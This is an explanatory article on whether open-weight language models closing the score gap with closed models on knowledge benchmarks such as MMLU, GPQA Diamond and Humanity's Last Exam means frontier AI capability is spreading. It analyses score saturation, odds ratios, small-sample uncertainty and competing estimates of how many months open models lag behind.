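# Does open models' catch-up on knowledge tests show that frontier AI capability is spreading?

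## What do knowledge benchmarks measure, and what would it mean for a capability to spread?

Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. On standard tests of academic and scientific knowledge, the strongest of them now score almost as well as the strongest closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Some observers take this as a sign that abilities first developed by a few well-funded laboratories are passing to everyone else. Others suspect that the tests make open models look stronger than they are, or doubt that a downloadable file changes much until people use it. The disagreement is partly about what the tests measure and partly about what "spreading" means.

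### Open and closed models

The AI systems discussed here are large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions or even trillions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

People can use a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, such as a website or a paid connection for programmers, and the weights stay on the company's machines. The developer of an open-weight model, or open model for short, has published the weights. People often call such models "open source", but the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reserves that term for models that also come with their code and training data. The weights matter most for the spread of capability because they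 are enough to run the model and alter it.

A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them has a complete working copy of the model on hardware the developer doesn't control, and can copy it again. The developer can take down its own download page, but it cannot delete existing copies or force their holders to accept a correction. A company that finds a fault in a closed model, by contrast, can change it for all users at once.

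Safeguards depend on the same difference. The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious accounts and close them. Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computer avoids the filters and account checks, and can remove the refusals with further training. The UK AI Security Institute judges that people can remove open models' safeguards quickly and cheaply, though it notes some promising countermeasures. It also says that people misuse closed models too, and that open release brings wider scrutiny and more competition.

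The "frontier" is the best performance any model has reached by a given date. Comparisons of published test scores usually leave out unreleased models, so they measure the distance to the frontier that outsiders can see.

### Four knowledge benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Knowledge benchmarks consist of questions with short answers that a computer can check. Four such benchmarks appear repeatedly in comparisons of open and closed models.

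The oldest is MMLU, which *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced to measure what a model has learned from its training text. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. University students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for the American medical licensing examination. One high-school mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, because both ends count. In the original set-up, the researchers counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability, so it did not have to write an answer. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5% right. The paper estimates, partly by guesswork, that experts would get about 89.8%, and leading models have since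 passed 90%.

That left little room for higher scores, so Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder version in *MMLU-Pro*. They removed 5,886 MMLU questions that more than four of eight small models could answer, then added science and engineering problems from a study website and two existing collections. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo wrote extra wrong answers to bring most questions from four options to ten, and human experts checked the result. The remaining MMLU questions therefore cover the same subject matter but have up to six more wrong options.

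Making the test harder also made it depend more on reasoning. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored 19.1 points higher on MMLU-Pro when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, but only 1.5 points higher on MMLU. Wang and colleagues also had experts examine 120 of its mistakes on MMLU-Pro. They attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to calculation errors. MMLU-Pro is therefore only loosely a "knowledge benchmark", because it tests short chains of reasoning as well as recall.

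GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. Skilled and motivated people from outside the field score 34%, according to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), a survey of such tests. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a public library of test code, reports 65% for PhD-level experts in the relevant field. Most comparisons use GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes as higher-quality. Experts score 69.7% on it.

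A sample physics question asks which of four energy differences, from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, would let an observer clearly tell two energy levels apart. A physicist would work out how blurred each level is and pick a difference larger than the blur. A clever test-taker could skip the physics. A larger difference is always easier to see, so if only one option is right, it must be the largest.

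GPQA Diamond has so few questions that each is worth half a percentage point, which limits what a narrow gap can mean. In runs of three closed models from December 2025, Inspect Evals reported standard errors, a measure of the chance variation in a score, of 1.8 to 3.4 points. A two-point lead on a single run is well within that variation.

Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, was intended to be the last test of its kind that anyone would need. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, wrote the questions for co-authorship and a share of $500,000 in prizes. The organisers first tested each question on several leading models and dropped those the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions for human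 review, and the public set contains 2,500. One asks how many paired tendons a small oval bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, with no options to choose from. The organisers excluded open-ended questions and anything related to weapons of mass destruction.

The four tests differ in the score a model would get by guessing blindly. The guessing scores below for MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam are calculated from each test's mix of question formats.

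| Test | Questions | Answer format | Score from guessing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15,908 | Four options | 25% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | Ten options for 83% of questions, fewer for the rest | About 11% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | Four options | 25% | Inspect Evals |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Five or more options for 24% of questions, an exact short answer for the rest | At most about 5% | Phan and colleagues |

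Guessing makes models look more alike than they are. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers on a four-option test and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A model that knows 80% of the answers scores 85%, and one that knows 60% scores 70%, so a 20-point gap in knowledge becomes a 15-point gap in scores. The formula is only a first approximation, because real models can often rule out some of the options.

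### Three senses of diffusion

People who say that a capability has spread, or diffused, may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that someone has trained a model with that capability and put its weights online.

A stronger claim is that many people can run the model. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it needs 2.8 terabytes of fast memory to run at a useful speed, far more than an ordinary home computer has. Most people who wanted to use such a model would rent machines or pay a hosting company, which can set rules and keep records much as the developer of a closed model does. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, accordingly treats models that fit on a consumer graphics card as a separate question from the best open models of any size.

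The strongest claim is that people use the ability to write software, run experiments or carry out attacks, and succeed where they otherwise would not have.

In their general account of AI, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate progress in methods from progress in applications. They argue that benchmarks measure progress in methods, though people often take them to measure progress in applications. Narayanan's slides of the same title set out a sequence from invention through innovation to diffusion. Language models are an invention, and a code editor built on one is an innovation. Diffusion starts when individuals make simple apps with the editor and continues as habits and organisations adapt. On this scheme, publishing a model's weights belongs near the beginning of the sequence, however capable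 the model is.

A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, gives an example of how far use can lag behind access. It reports that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models (which reason at length before they answer) nearly a year after the first release. Usage rose sharply only when OpenAI's GPT-5 introduced automatic switching between models. Institutions can be even slower, and the guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology.

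The amount of adoption required depends on the effect. Raising national productivity takes millions of users and reorganised firms, while a cyberattack takes one competent group. Misuse can therefore meet the strongest definition of diffusion with almost no diffusion in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

### From equal scores to changed behaviour

The argument that catch-up on knowledge tests shows frontier capability spreading has four steps:

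1. Models with equal scores have equal knowledge.
2. Models with equal knowledge are equally able at real tasks.
3. Published weights give people usable access to that ability.
4. Usable access changes what people do.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. Two models with equal scores may differ in knowledge if one model's training data contained the test questions, or if both score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish them.

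Researchers have long worried about inferring ability from knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2020 that GPT-3 could recite the order of operations in arithmetic but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this shows remarkably little about whether it can practise law, because the exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to skills that are hard to examine by computer. Phan and colleagues write that a high score on their own test would show expert-level performance on closed questions but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

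Some evidence makes the first half of the argument unnecessary. If researchers give an open model a realistic task and it succeeds, they don't need to infer from an exam score that it can do the task. An open model also doesn't always have to match the frontier to cause harm or bring benefit. If a task requires a fixed level of skill, an open model that reaches that level can do it, even if the frontier has since advanced.

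Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, is among those who think the trend shows capability spreading. In *Import AI 465*, an issue of his newsletter, he discusses the UK AI Security Institute's cyber security test results and concludes that the gap is shrinking between a frontier that companies can control and a "lawless openly diffused frontier". He expects models like Kimi K3 to undercut most AI policy, which assumes that governments can put pressure on a small number of companies. But he also writes that open models can be "superficially quite strong" while lacking some of the best closed models' ability to generalise. He finds Kimi K3 brittle and suspects that this comes from tuning it to the benchmarks.

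The UK AI Security Institute also reports mixed evidence. Its trends report says the gap between open and closed models narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. The lower figure comes from an index of mainstream benchmarks and the higher from longer practical tasks. The Institute suggests that developers behind the frontier may tune their models more heavily to the well-known tests, or that open models may have more trouble with long tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts are about the effects of AI, which they expect to arrive gradually even if capabilities keep advancing fast. A shorter lag between closed and open models would therefore not by itself lead them to expect faster change.

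## How has the score gap on knowledge tests changed since 2023?

In July 2023 GPT-4 led the best open model by 17.5 points on MMLU. By the end of 2024 the best closed model led by a tenth of a point. The gap on GPQA Diamond has gone up and down, and in mid-2026 it was about four points or less. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is much harder, the best closed model was still about ten points ahead. Some of the narrowing is real catch-up, but some comes from the scoring scale, because two models of unequal ability get nearly the same score on a test that is easy for both.

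### MMLU

In July 2023, Meta released its open model Llama 2 and compared it with closed models in *Llama 2* (2023). The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, scored 68.9% on MMLU, compared with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 70.0% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was close to GPT-3.5 on MMLU but still well behind it on programming tests. Meta ran the Llama 2 tests and took the GPT scores from OpenAI.

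The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), puts closed models' lead over open models at 15.9 points in late 2023 and 0.1 points at the end of 2024. It attributes the narrowing largely to Llama 3.1, whose 405-billion-parameter version Meta released in July 2024, and then to other open models such as DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024.

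Few developers of leading models have published new MMLU scores since scores passed 90%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published no MMLU scores for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. It cautions that a company may also drop a test because of its cost or to make a model look better.

MMLU-Pro, the harder successor, is in much the same state. In early 2026 the fifteen best models on its leaderboard scored between 87.0% and 91.2%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5 scored 87.8%, slightly more than GPT-5.2's 87.4%, but OpenAI's o1, from 2024, beat both with 89.3%. Differences this small probably no longer track ability, since o1 is unlikely to be more capable than a model OpenAI released a year later.

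A test is saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measures saturation by comparing the spread of the top scores with the uncertainty in them. On LiveBench, whose organisers regularly replace the questions, the top models were only 1.09 points apart, about a ninth of the uncertainty. Replacing questions therefore doesn't prevent saturation if the models can all answer the new ones equally well. The study found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI testing.

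The 2026 AI Index no longer compares open and closed models on MMLU. Its only comparison of the two over time comes from Arena, a website where people read two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings. The best closed model led the best open model by 174 points in May 2023, 7 points in August 2024 and 49 points in March 2026. On the standard Elo formula, it would have won 73%, 51% and 57% of votes between the two.

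Arena has no maximum score, so a stronger model can always pull ahead. Its ratings show the gap reopening after the MMLU gap had closed, but that doesn't prove the difference in knowledge grew. Voters may prefer a well-presented answer to a correct one, and Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that developers can tune models to the site. The Arena figures in the two editions also don't form one series. The 2025 edition shows the gap still shrinking in February 2025, while the 2026 edition, which uses ratings adjusted for writing style, shows it at its smallest in August 2024.

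### GPQA Diamond

No single evaluator has covered GPQA Diamond from 2023 to 2026. Epoch AI ran the 2023 and 2024 models itself with nearly identical prompts. For 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran two sets of tests, reported in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), both of which are Chinese open models. The latest pair of scores comes from an open-model developer, in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

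| Date | Closed model | Open model | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | GPT-4, 33% | Llama 2 70B, 25% | 8 | Epoch AI |
| December 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, 43% | Mixtral 8x7B, 29% | 14 | Epoch AI |
| July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 56% | Llama 3.1 405B, 51% | 5 | Epoch AI |
| Late 2024 | o1 | Phi-4 | 20 | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, 96% | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 90% | 6 | CAISI |
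| June 2026 | GPT-5.5, 95.5% | GLM-5.2, 91.4% | 4.1 | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 94.1% | Kimi K3, 93.5% | 0.6 | Moonshot AI |

The dates are approximate and mostly follow the open model's release. The first gap on GPQA Diamond is small because the test was too hard for both models. Llama 2 scored exactly what random guessing would, and GPT-4 did little better, so the difference that was clear on MMLU was barely visible on GPQA Diamond.

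The gap on GPQA Diamond had fallen to five points by July 2024, but it widened again with o1, a "thinking" model that had an advantage on multi-step science problems. In December 2024, around the time the MMLU gap reached 0.1 points, o1 led Phi-4, Microsoft's open model, by 20 points on GPQA Diamond. The two figures come from different organisations, which may not have compared the same models. Even so, MMLU scores alone would not have shown the 20-point gap, which is the largest in the table.

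The 2026 gaps depend partly on who ran the test. Moonshot's table gives GPT-5.5 a score of 93.5%, the same as its own Kimi K3 and two points lower than CAISI measured for GPT-5.5. That two-point difference is larger than the 0.6-point gap Moonshot reports between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. I would not infer from it that Moonshot inflated Kimi K3's score. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers and got 90.4% in its later report, which supports DeepSeek's own figure, at least on this test. DeepSeek claims 90.1%, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*.

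### Humanity's Last Exam

The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from under 10% to 38.3% between 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI. By mid-2026, leading models answered about half the questions correctly, which still left plenty of room for strong models' scores to differ.

*DeepSeek V4* reproduces DeepSeek's own comparison from April 2026, in which V4 Pro scored 37.7% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4%, a gap of 6.7 points. In July, Moonshot AI reported 43.5% for Kimi K3 and 53.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a gap of 9.8 points. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large on 2,500 questions. When the two models could use tools, they scored 56.0% and 63.0%, a gap of 7 points.

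The open models' developers published these figures and had an incentive to make their models look good, which makes the remaining gaps more credible. Two comparisons, made three months apart with different models, are too few to establish a trend.

The size of the gap depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Kimi K3 was one point behind GPT-5.6 Sol without tools and two points ahead of GPT-5.5. It also scored 0.9 points higher than Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, but lower on Humanity's Last Exam. Kimi K3 has caught up with some leading closed models on both tests, but not with the best one on Humanity's Last Exam, the harder of the two.

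### How a fixed difference in ability can produce a small gap

Exam designers have long needed to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the paper. Item response theory does this by estimating both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI uses its simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a given AI model answers a given question correctly. The model's ability is θ (theta) and the question's difficulty is δ (delta), both on the same scale. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where e is about 2.718, turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, x is 0 and the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The name "one-parameter" refers to the single number, δ, that describes each question.

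Researchers estimate these numbers from a table of which models answered which questions correctly. A program adjusts every θ and δ until the predicted probabilities match the table as closely as possible.

The consequence for score gaps is easier to see in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The formula above is equivalent to

p/(1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

If two models answer the same question, the ratio of their odds of answering correctly is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are their abilities. The question's difficulty cancels out, so a fixed difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every question.

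CAISI reports ability on an Elo-like scale, where 400 points again mean a tenfold difference in odds. Its pooled estimate across five fields gave GPT-5.5 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. The 460-point difference corresponds to a factor of 10^(460/400), or about 14, in the odds. CAISI's margins of error imply a range of roughly 11 to 18 for this factor, if the errors in the two estimates are independent.

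The table below keeps the odds 14 to 1 apart and varies only the difficulty of the question.

| Question | Weaker model's odds | Weaker model's score | Stronger model's odds | Stronger model's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 1 to 99 | 1% | 14 to 99 | 12% | 11 |
| Middling | 1 to 1 | 50% | 14 to 1 | 93% | 43 |
| Easy | 9 to 1 | 90% | 126 to 1 | 99% | 9 |
| Very easy | 99 to 1 | 99% | 1,386 to 1 | 99.9% | 0.9 |

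Suppose a company releases a better closed model every year, and open models improve at the same pace. A test that was moderately hard for the weaker open model in the first year becomes easy for it later. The score gap on that test falls from 43 points to 9 and then below 1, although the difference in ability hasn't changed.

This can't fully explain the narrowing on MMLU. GPT-4 scored 86.4% and Llama 2 scored 68.9%, so GPT-4's odds of answering correctly were about 2.9 times Llama 2's. If that ratio had persisted while the best closed model rose to 90%, the best open model would have scored about 76%, leaving a gap of 14 points. The actual gap was 0.1 points. Open models did catch up on MMLU, though it's unclear from the scores alone how much of the improvement came from knowledge and how much from familiarity with the test.

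On newer tests, converting points to odds can change which gap looks larger. The scores below, for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, come from DeepSeek's comparison. SimpleQA-Verified, the last test, requires short factual answers. The ratios are rough because I calculated them from average scores, and each test mixes questions of different difficulty.

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
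|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 91.0% | 87.5% | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.3% | 90.1% | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 44.4% | 37.7% | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 75.6% | 57.9% | 17.7 | 2.3 |

DeepSeek is furthest behind on SimpleQA-Verified, whether the gap is measured in points or in odds. Its gap on Humanity's Last Exam is larger than its gap on GPQA Diamond in points but smaller in odds.

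The one-parameter model also simplifies by giving each AI model a single ability for all subjects, so it cannot represent an AI model that is strong in chemistry and weak in programming. It has no term for guessing either, so its predicted score falls towards zero as difficulty increases, whereas an AI model that guesses on GPQA Diamond still gets about 25%. The formula therefore suits the high scores of 2026 better than the near-chance scores of 2023.

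### What 198 questions can show

GPQA Diamond's 198 questions are a small sample of the science questions it could have included, and a model's score would change somewhat on a different set of equal difficulty. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the model's overall score as a proportion and n is the number of questions. At a score of 90%, the standard error is 2.1 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about four points either side of the score. Running the test again evens out random variation in the model's answers but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

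CAISI's scores for GPT-5.5 and the open model GLM-5.2 correspond to 189 and 181 right answers, so GPT-5.5's 4.1-point lead is a difference of eight questions. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's true lead runs from about minus one point to plus nine. In the same tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview got 184 right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 180, one fewer than GLM-5.2.

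Because all the models answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison could be more precise. GPT-5.5 may have gained its eight-question lead by solving eight questions that GLM-5.2 missed and missing none that GLM-5.2 solved. Equally able models would produce such a lopsided result less than 1% of the time. GPT-5.5 may instead have solved 14 questions that GLM-5.2 missed and missed 6 that GLM-5.2 solved. In that case, equally able models would produce a lead at least as large, in either direction, about 12% of the time. The published totals don't show which of these happened.

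Distinguishing a score of 95% from one of 94% with reasonable confidence takes about 4,000 questions, if the errors are independent. MMLU has more than enough, and its standard error at 88% is only about 0.3 points. However, the questions that top-scoring models still get wrong may be poor measures of ability.

One reason is that some official answers are wrong. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in several parts of MMLU. A model that gives the correct answer when the key is wrong loses the point, so the practical maximum is below 100%. On GPQA Diamond, each wrong answer in the key lowers that maximum by half a percentage point. A model that has memorised the key could outscore one that works out the true answers.

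A few faulty questions could hide a large difference in ability. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 179 of the 198 questions right and GPT-5.5 got 189. If all the questions were sound and equally difficult, a model with 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of answering correctly would get 196 or 197. But if eight official answers are wrong and neither model happens to match them, DeepSeek V4 Pro has 179 right and 11 wrong on the other 190 questions. Multiplying those odds by 14 gives 189 right answers, the same as GPT-5.5's score.

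This calculation isn't evidence that GPQA Diamond has eight wrong answers, because eight questions too hard for either model would have the same effect. GPT-5.5's advantage may also be much smaller in science than across the five fields pooled, in which case the two scores need no special explanation. The GPQA Diamond scores can't show which explanation is right, because both would produce the same totals.

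### What a closed gap establishes

A high score on an old test is still evidence of an absolute level of performance. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI's o3 was the first model to exceed HAI's human expert baseline on GPQA Diamond, scoring 87.7% in late 2024. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, scored 91.4%. If that score reflects real skill at such questions rather than exposure to them, open models now have that skill.

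The claim that open models equal the frontier is much stronger, and a tie near the maximum score supports it only weakly. The scores of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond are compatible with a modest difference in ability. If a few of the questions are bad, they are also compatible with a 14-fold difference in the odds of answering correctly. A wide gap on a test where scores are well below the maximum is more informative. Humanity's Last Exam shows that at least one closed model was still clearly ahead of the best open models on difficult academic questions in July 2026.

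Points are also a poor measure of change over time. On GPQA Diamond, the closed model's advantage in odds rose from a factor of about 1.2 in July 2024 to about 2.0 in June 2026, even though the gap in points fell slightly, from five to four. Neither odds figure is precise, because the test has only 198 questions. Another way to measure the gap is by how long ago closed models reached the level that open models have now. By that measure, Epoch AI estimates that open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026.

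## How many months behind are open models?

Most general estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the best open models two to six months behind the best closed ones. Much of the variation comes from the rules for measuring the lag, such as whether a near-tie counts as catching up and whether the measured lag keeps growing after an open model comes out. Some estimates show the lag shrinking since early 2025, while others show it holding steady or growing slightly.

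### Timing a single level

The simplest way to measure the lag is to pick a test score and count the months between when a closed model first reaches it and when an open model does.

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024, and it reached new levels on several tests. DeepSeek published the weights of its own "thinking" model, DeepSeek-R1, on 20 January 2025. R1 was the first open model to reach several of the same levels. The releases were 130 days apart, so open models lagged by about 4.3 months at each of those levels.

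Researchers can measure the lag this way at many score levels, say every five percentage points on a dozen tests, and average the results. Gaps in testing can distort the average. If nobody tested the first open model capable of scoring 60%, a later one is counted instead and the lag looks too long, while a missing closed model makes it look too short. The first model to cross a level is also often one whose score came out a little high by chance. Testers tend to run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early crossing.

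The best models already score near the maximum on saturated tests such as MMLU, so there are almost no new score levels at which to measure how long open models take to catch up. Tracking the lag over several years therefore requires combining results from tests of different difficulty.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, or ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. Suppose one model took tests A and B, and another took tests B and C. Their scores on B show which model is stronger and by how much, so we can work out how hard A is compared with C, although no model took both. With enough of these overlaps, a program can place every model and test on one scale.

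The formula resembles the one-parameter model that CAISI uses:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same logistic function as before. The new term, α, varies by benchmark and sets how quickly scores rise with capability. If all the tasks on a benchmark are about equally hard, α is large, and a modest improvement takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. If the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, α is small and scores rise slowly. CAISI's version requires data on which questions each model got right, whereas this one requires only each model's overall score on each benchmark.

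Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models overlap too little with the rest. The program fits C, D and α to these scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, because adding the same number to every C and D changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every α. The researchers therefore fixed the scale by giving one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI's published index stretches and shifts the scale so that GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150.

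The program does not use release dates, yet its estimates of the leading models' capability rise over time in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). On a chart with one line for the best closed model and another for the best open model, the horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in months, and the vertical distance is the gap in capability.

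A four-month lag is about as large as the spread among the leading models of late 2025. The ten best models in the study, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other. That is a little over four months of progress at the average rate.

Like CAISI's model, the formula gives each AI model a single ability score. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for an average of about 81% of the variation between models. Some of the remaining variation comes from specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicts on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, and several did worse on a benchmark that involves images. Open models can also be closer to the frontier on some tasks than on others. In September 2026, Epoch AI found them about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-assembled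 IKEA furniture.

### Lag at release and lag today

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model matched Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier, on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and Claude Fable 5.1 was 93 days old. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the lag as 64 days at release and 93 days "today".

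A model's score on a fixed index stays the same after release, so the current lag grows by one day each day until a better open model is released. New closed models don't affect it. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index on 3 December with 368 points to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337, but the lag would still have been 93 days if Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 500.

The average lag over all days is therefore longer than the average over release days. Suppose a new leading open model comes out every three months and is three months behind on its release day. The lag then grows from three months to six before the next release, and averages four and a half. Raschka finds that several flagship open models were roughly two to six months behind at release. A daily average for the same models would be higher, and how much higher would depend on how long each one remained the leading open model.

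### Looking backward and looking forward

All the lags so far measure how long ago a closed model was as good as the best open model. People worried about a new closed model usually want to know how long it will be before an open model matches it, which can't be measured until that open model exists.

An average of completed lags can leave out a long lead that open models haven't yet closed. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that no open model caught up with it until DeepSeek-V2, about 14 months later. In January 2024, GPT-4 had been ahead for more than nine months, but an average taken then would have excluded its lead, even though it was the most important one at the time.

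Leaving out unfinished leads can also create a false trend. If a researcher plots each lag at the release date of the closed model that began the lead, a closed model released three months ago appears only if an open model has already matched it. Its lag can therefore be at most three months, and the most recent lags will look short even if nothing has changed. Plotting each lag at the release date of the open model that ended the lead avoids this problem, but the chart then describes leads that began some time ago.

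A difference in growth rates further separates the two lags. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, estimated a lag of about 4.4 months using data from METR, a research nonprofit. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla also calculated that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones.

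Closed models have a doubling time of 5.5 months, so if they were at the open models' present level 4.4 months ago, they have gone through 4.4/5.5, or 0.8, of a doubling since then. Open models have a shorter doubling time of 3.9 months and would need 0.8 × 3.9, or about 3.1, months to reach the level closed models have now. On that assumption, the lag is 4.4 months looking back and about 3.1 months looking forward, but the forward figure is a forecast that holds only if open models keep up their pace.

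### Why the estimates differ

In 2024 Epoch AI put the lag at roughly one year. Its later estimates and those of others are much shorter.

| Estimate | Measure | Lag | How the lag is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (headline figure: 3) | Average over capability levels; statistical ties count as catching up |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Average over days; statistical ties count as catching up |
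| Mozilla, September 2026 | METR task lengths | 4.4 months | Fitted to the data for open and closed models |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, May 2024 to December 2026 | Roughly 2 to 6 months | At release, for several flagship models; the closed model's score must be at least as high |

How ties are treated makes the largest visible difference to the estimated lag. To allow for uncertainty in the ECI, Epoch AI draws random samples from its benchmark scores, with repeats allowed, and recalculates every model's capability from each sample. In its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in as few as 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI instead required the best estimate of the open model's capability to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose from four months to six.

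A model's lag can depend heavily on whether a small shortfall counts as a tie. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI, about two points below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. If that counts as a tie, Kimi K2.6 had caught up with Gemini 3 Pro and was less than five months behind the frontier on release. Otherwise, it had caught up only with the models before Gemini 3 Pro, and by 28 May, the end of Epoch AI's period, it would be more than six months behind.

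The 5% rule gives the shortest lag that the data don't rule out. Poorer data make open models look closer under this rule, because an open model with a less certain score plausibly ties with more closed models. Six months is therefore the better central estimate from the ECI, and four months is nearer the lower end of what the evidence allows.

The average gap in capability also seems too large for a four-month lag. Epoch AI puts it at 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, and compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Ties explain part of the discrepancy, and the uneven progress of closed models explains more. Closed models barely advanced in the three months after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. GPT-5.1, released on 13 November, scored slightly below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro, released five days later, scored 3.5 points above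 it. An open model that narrowly passed GPT-5 in the spring of 2026 had therefore caught up with the frontier of mid-November, so its lag is counted from then rather than from August.

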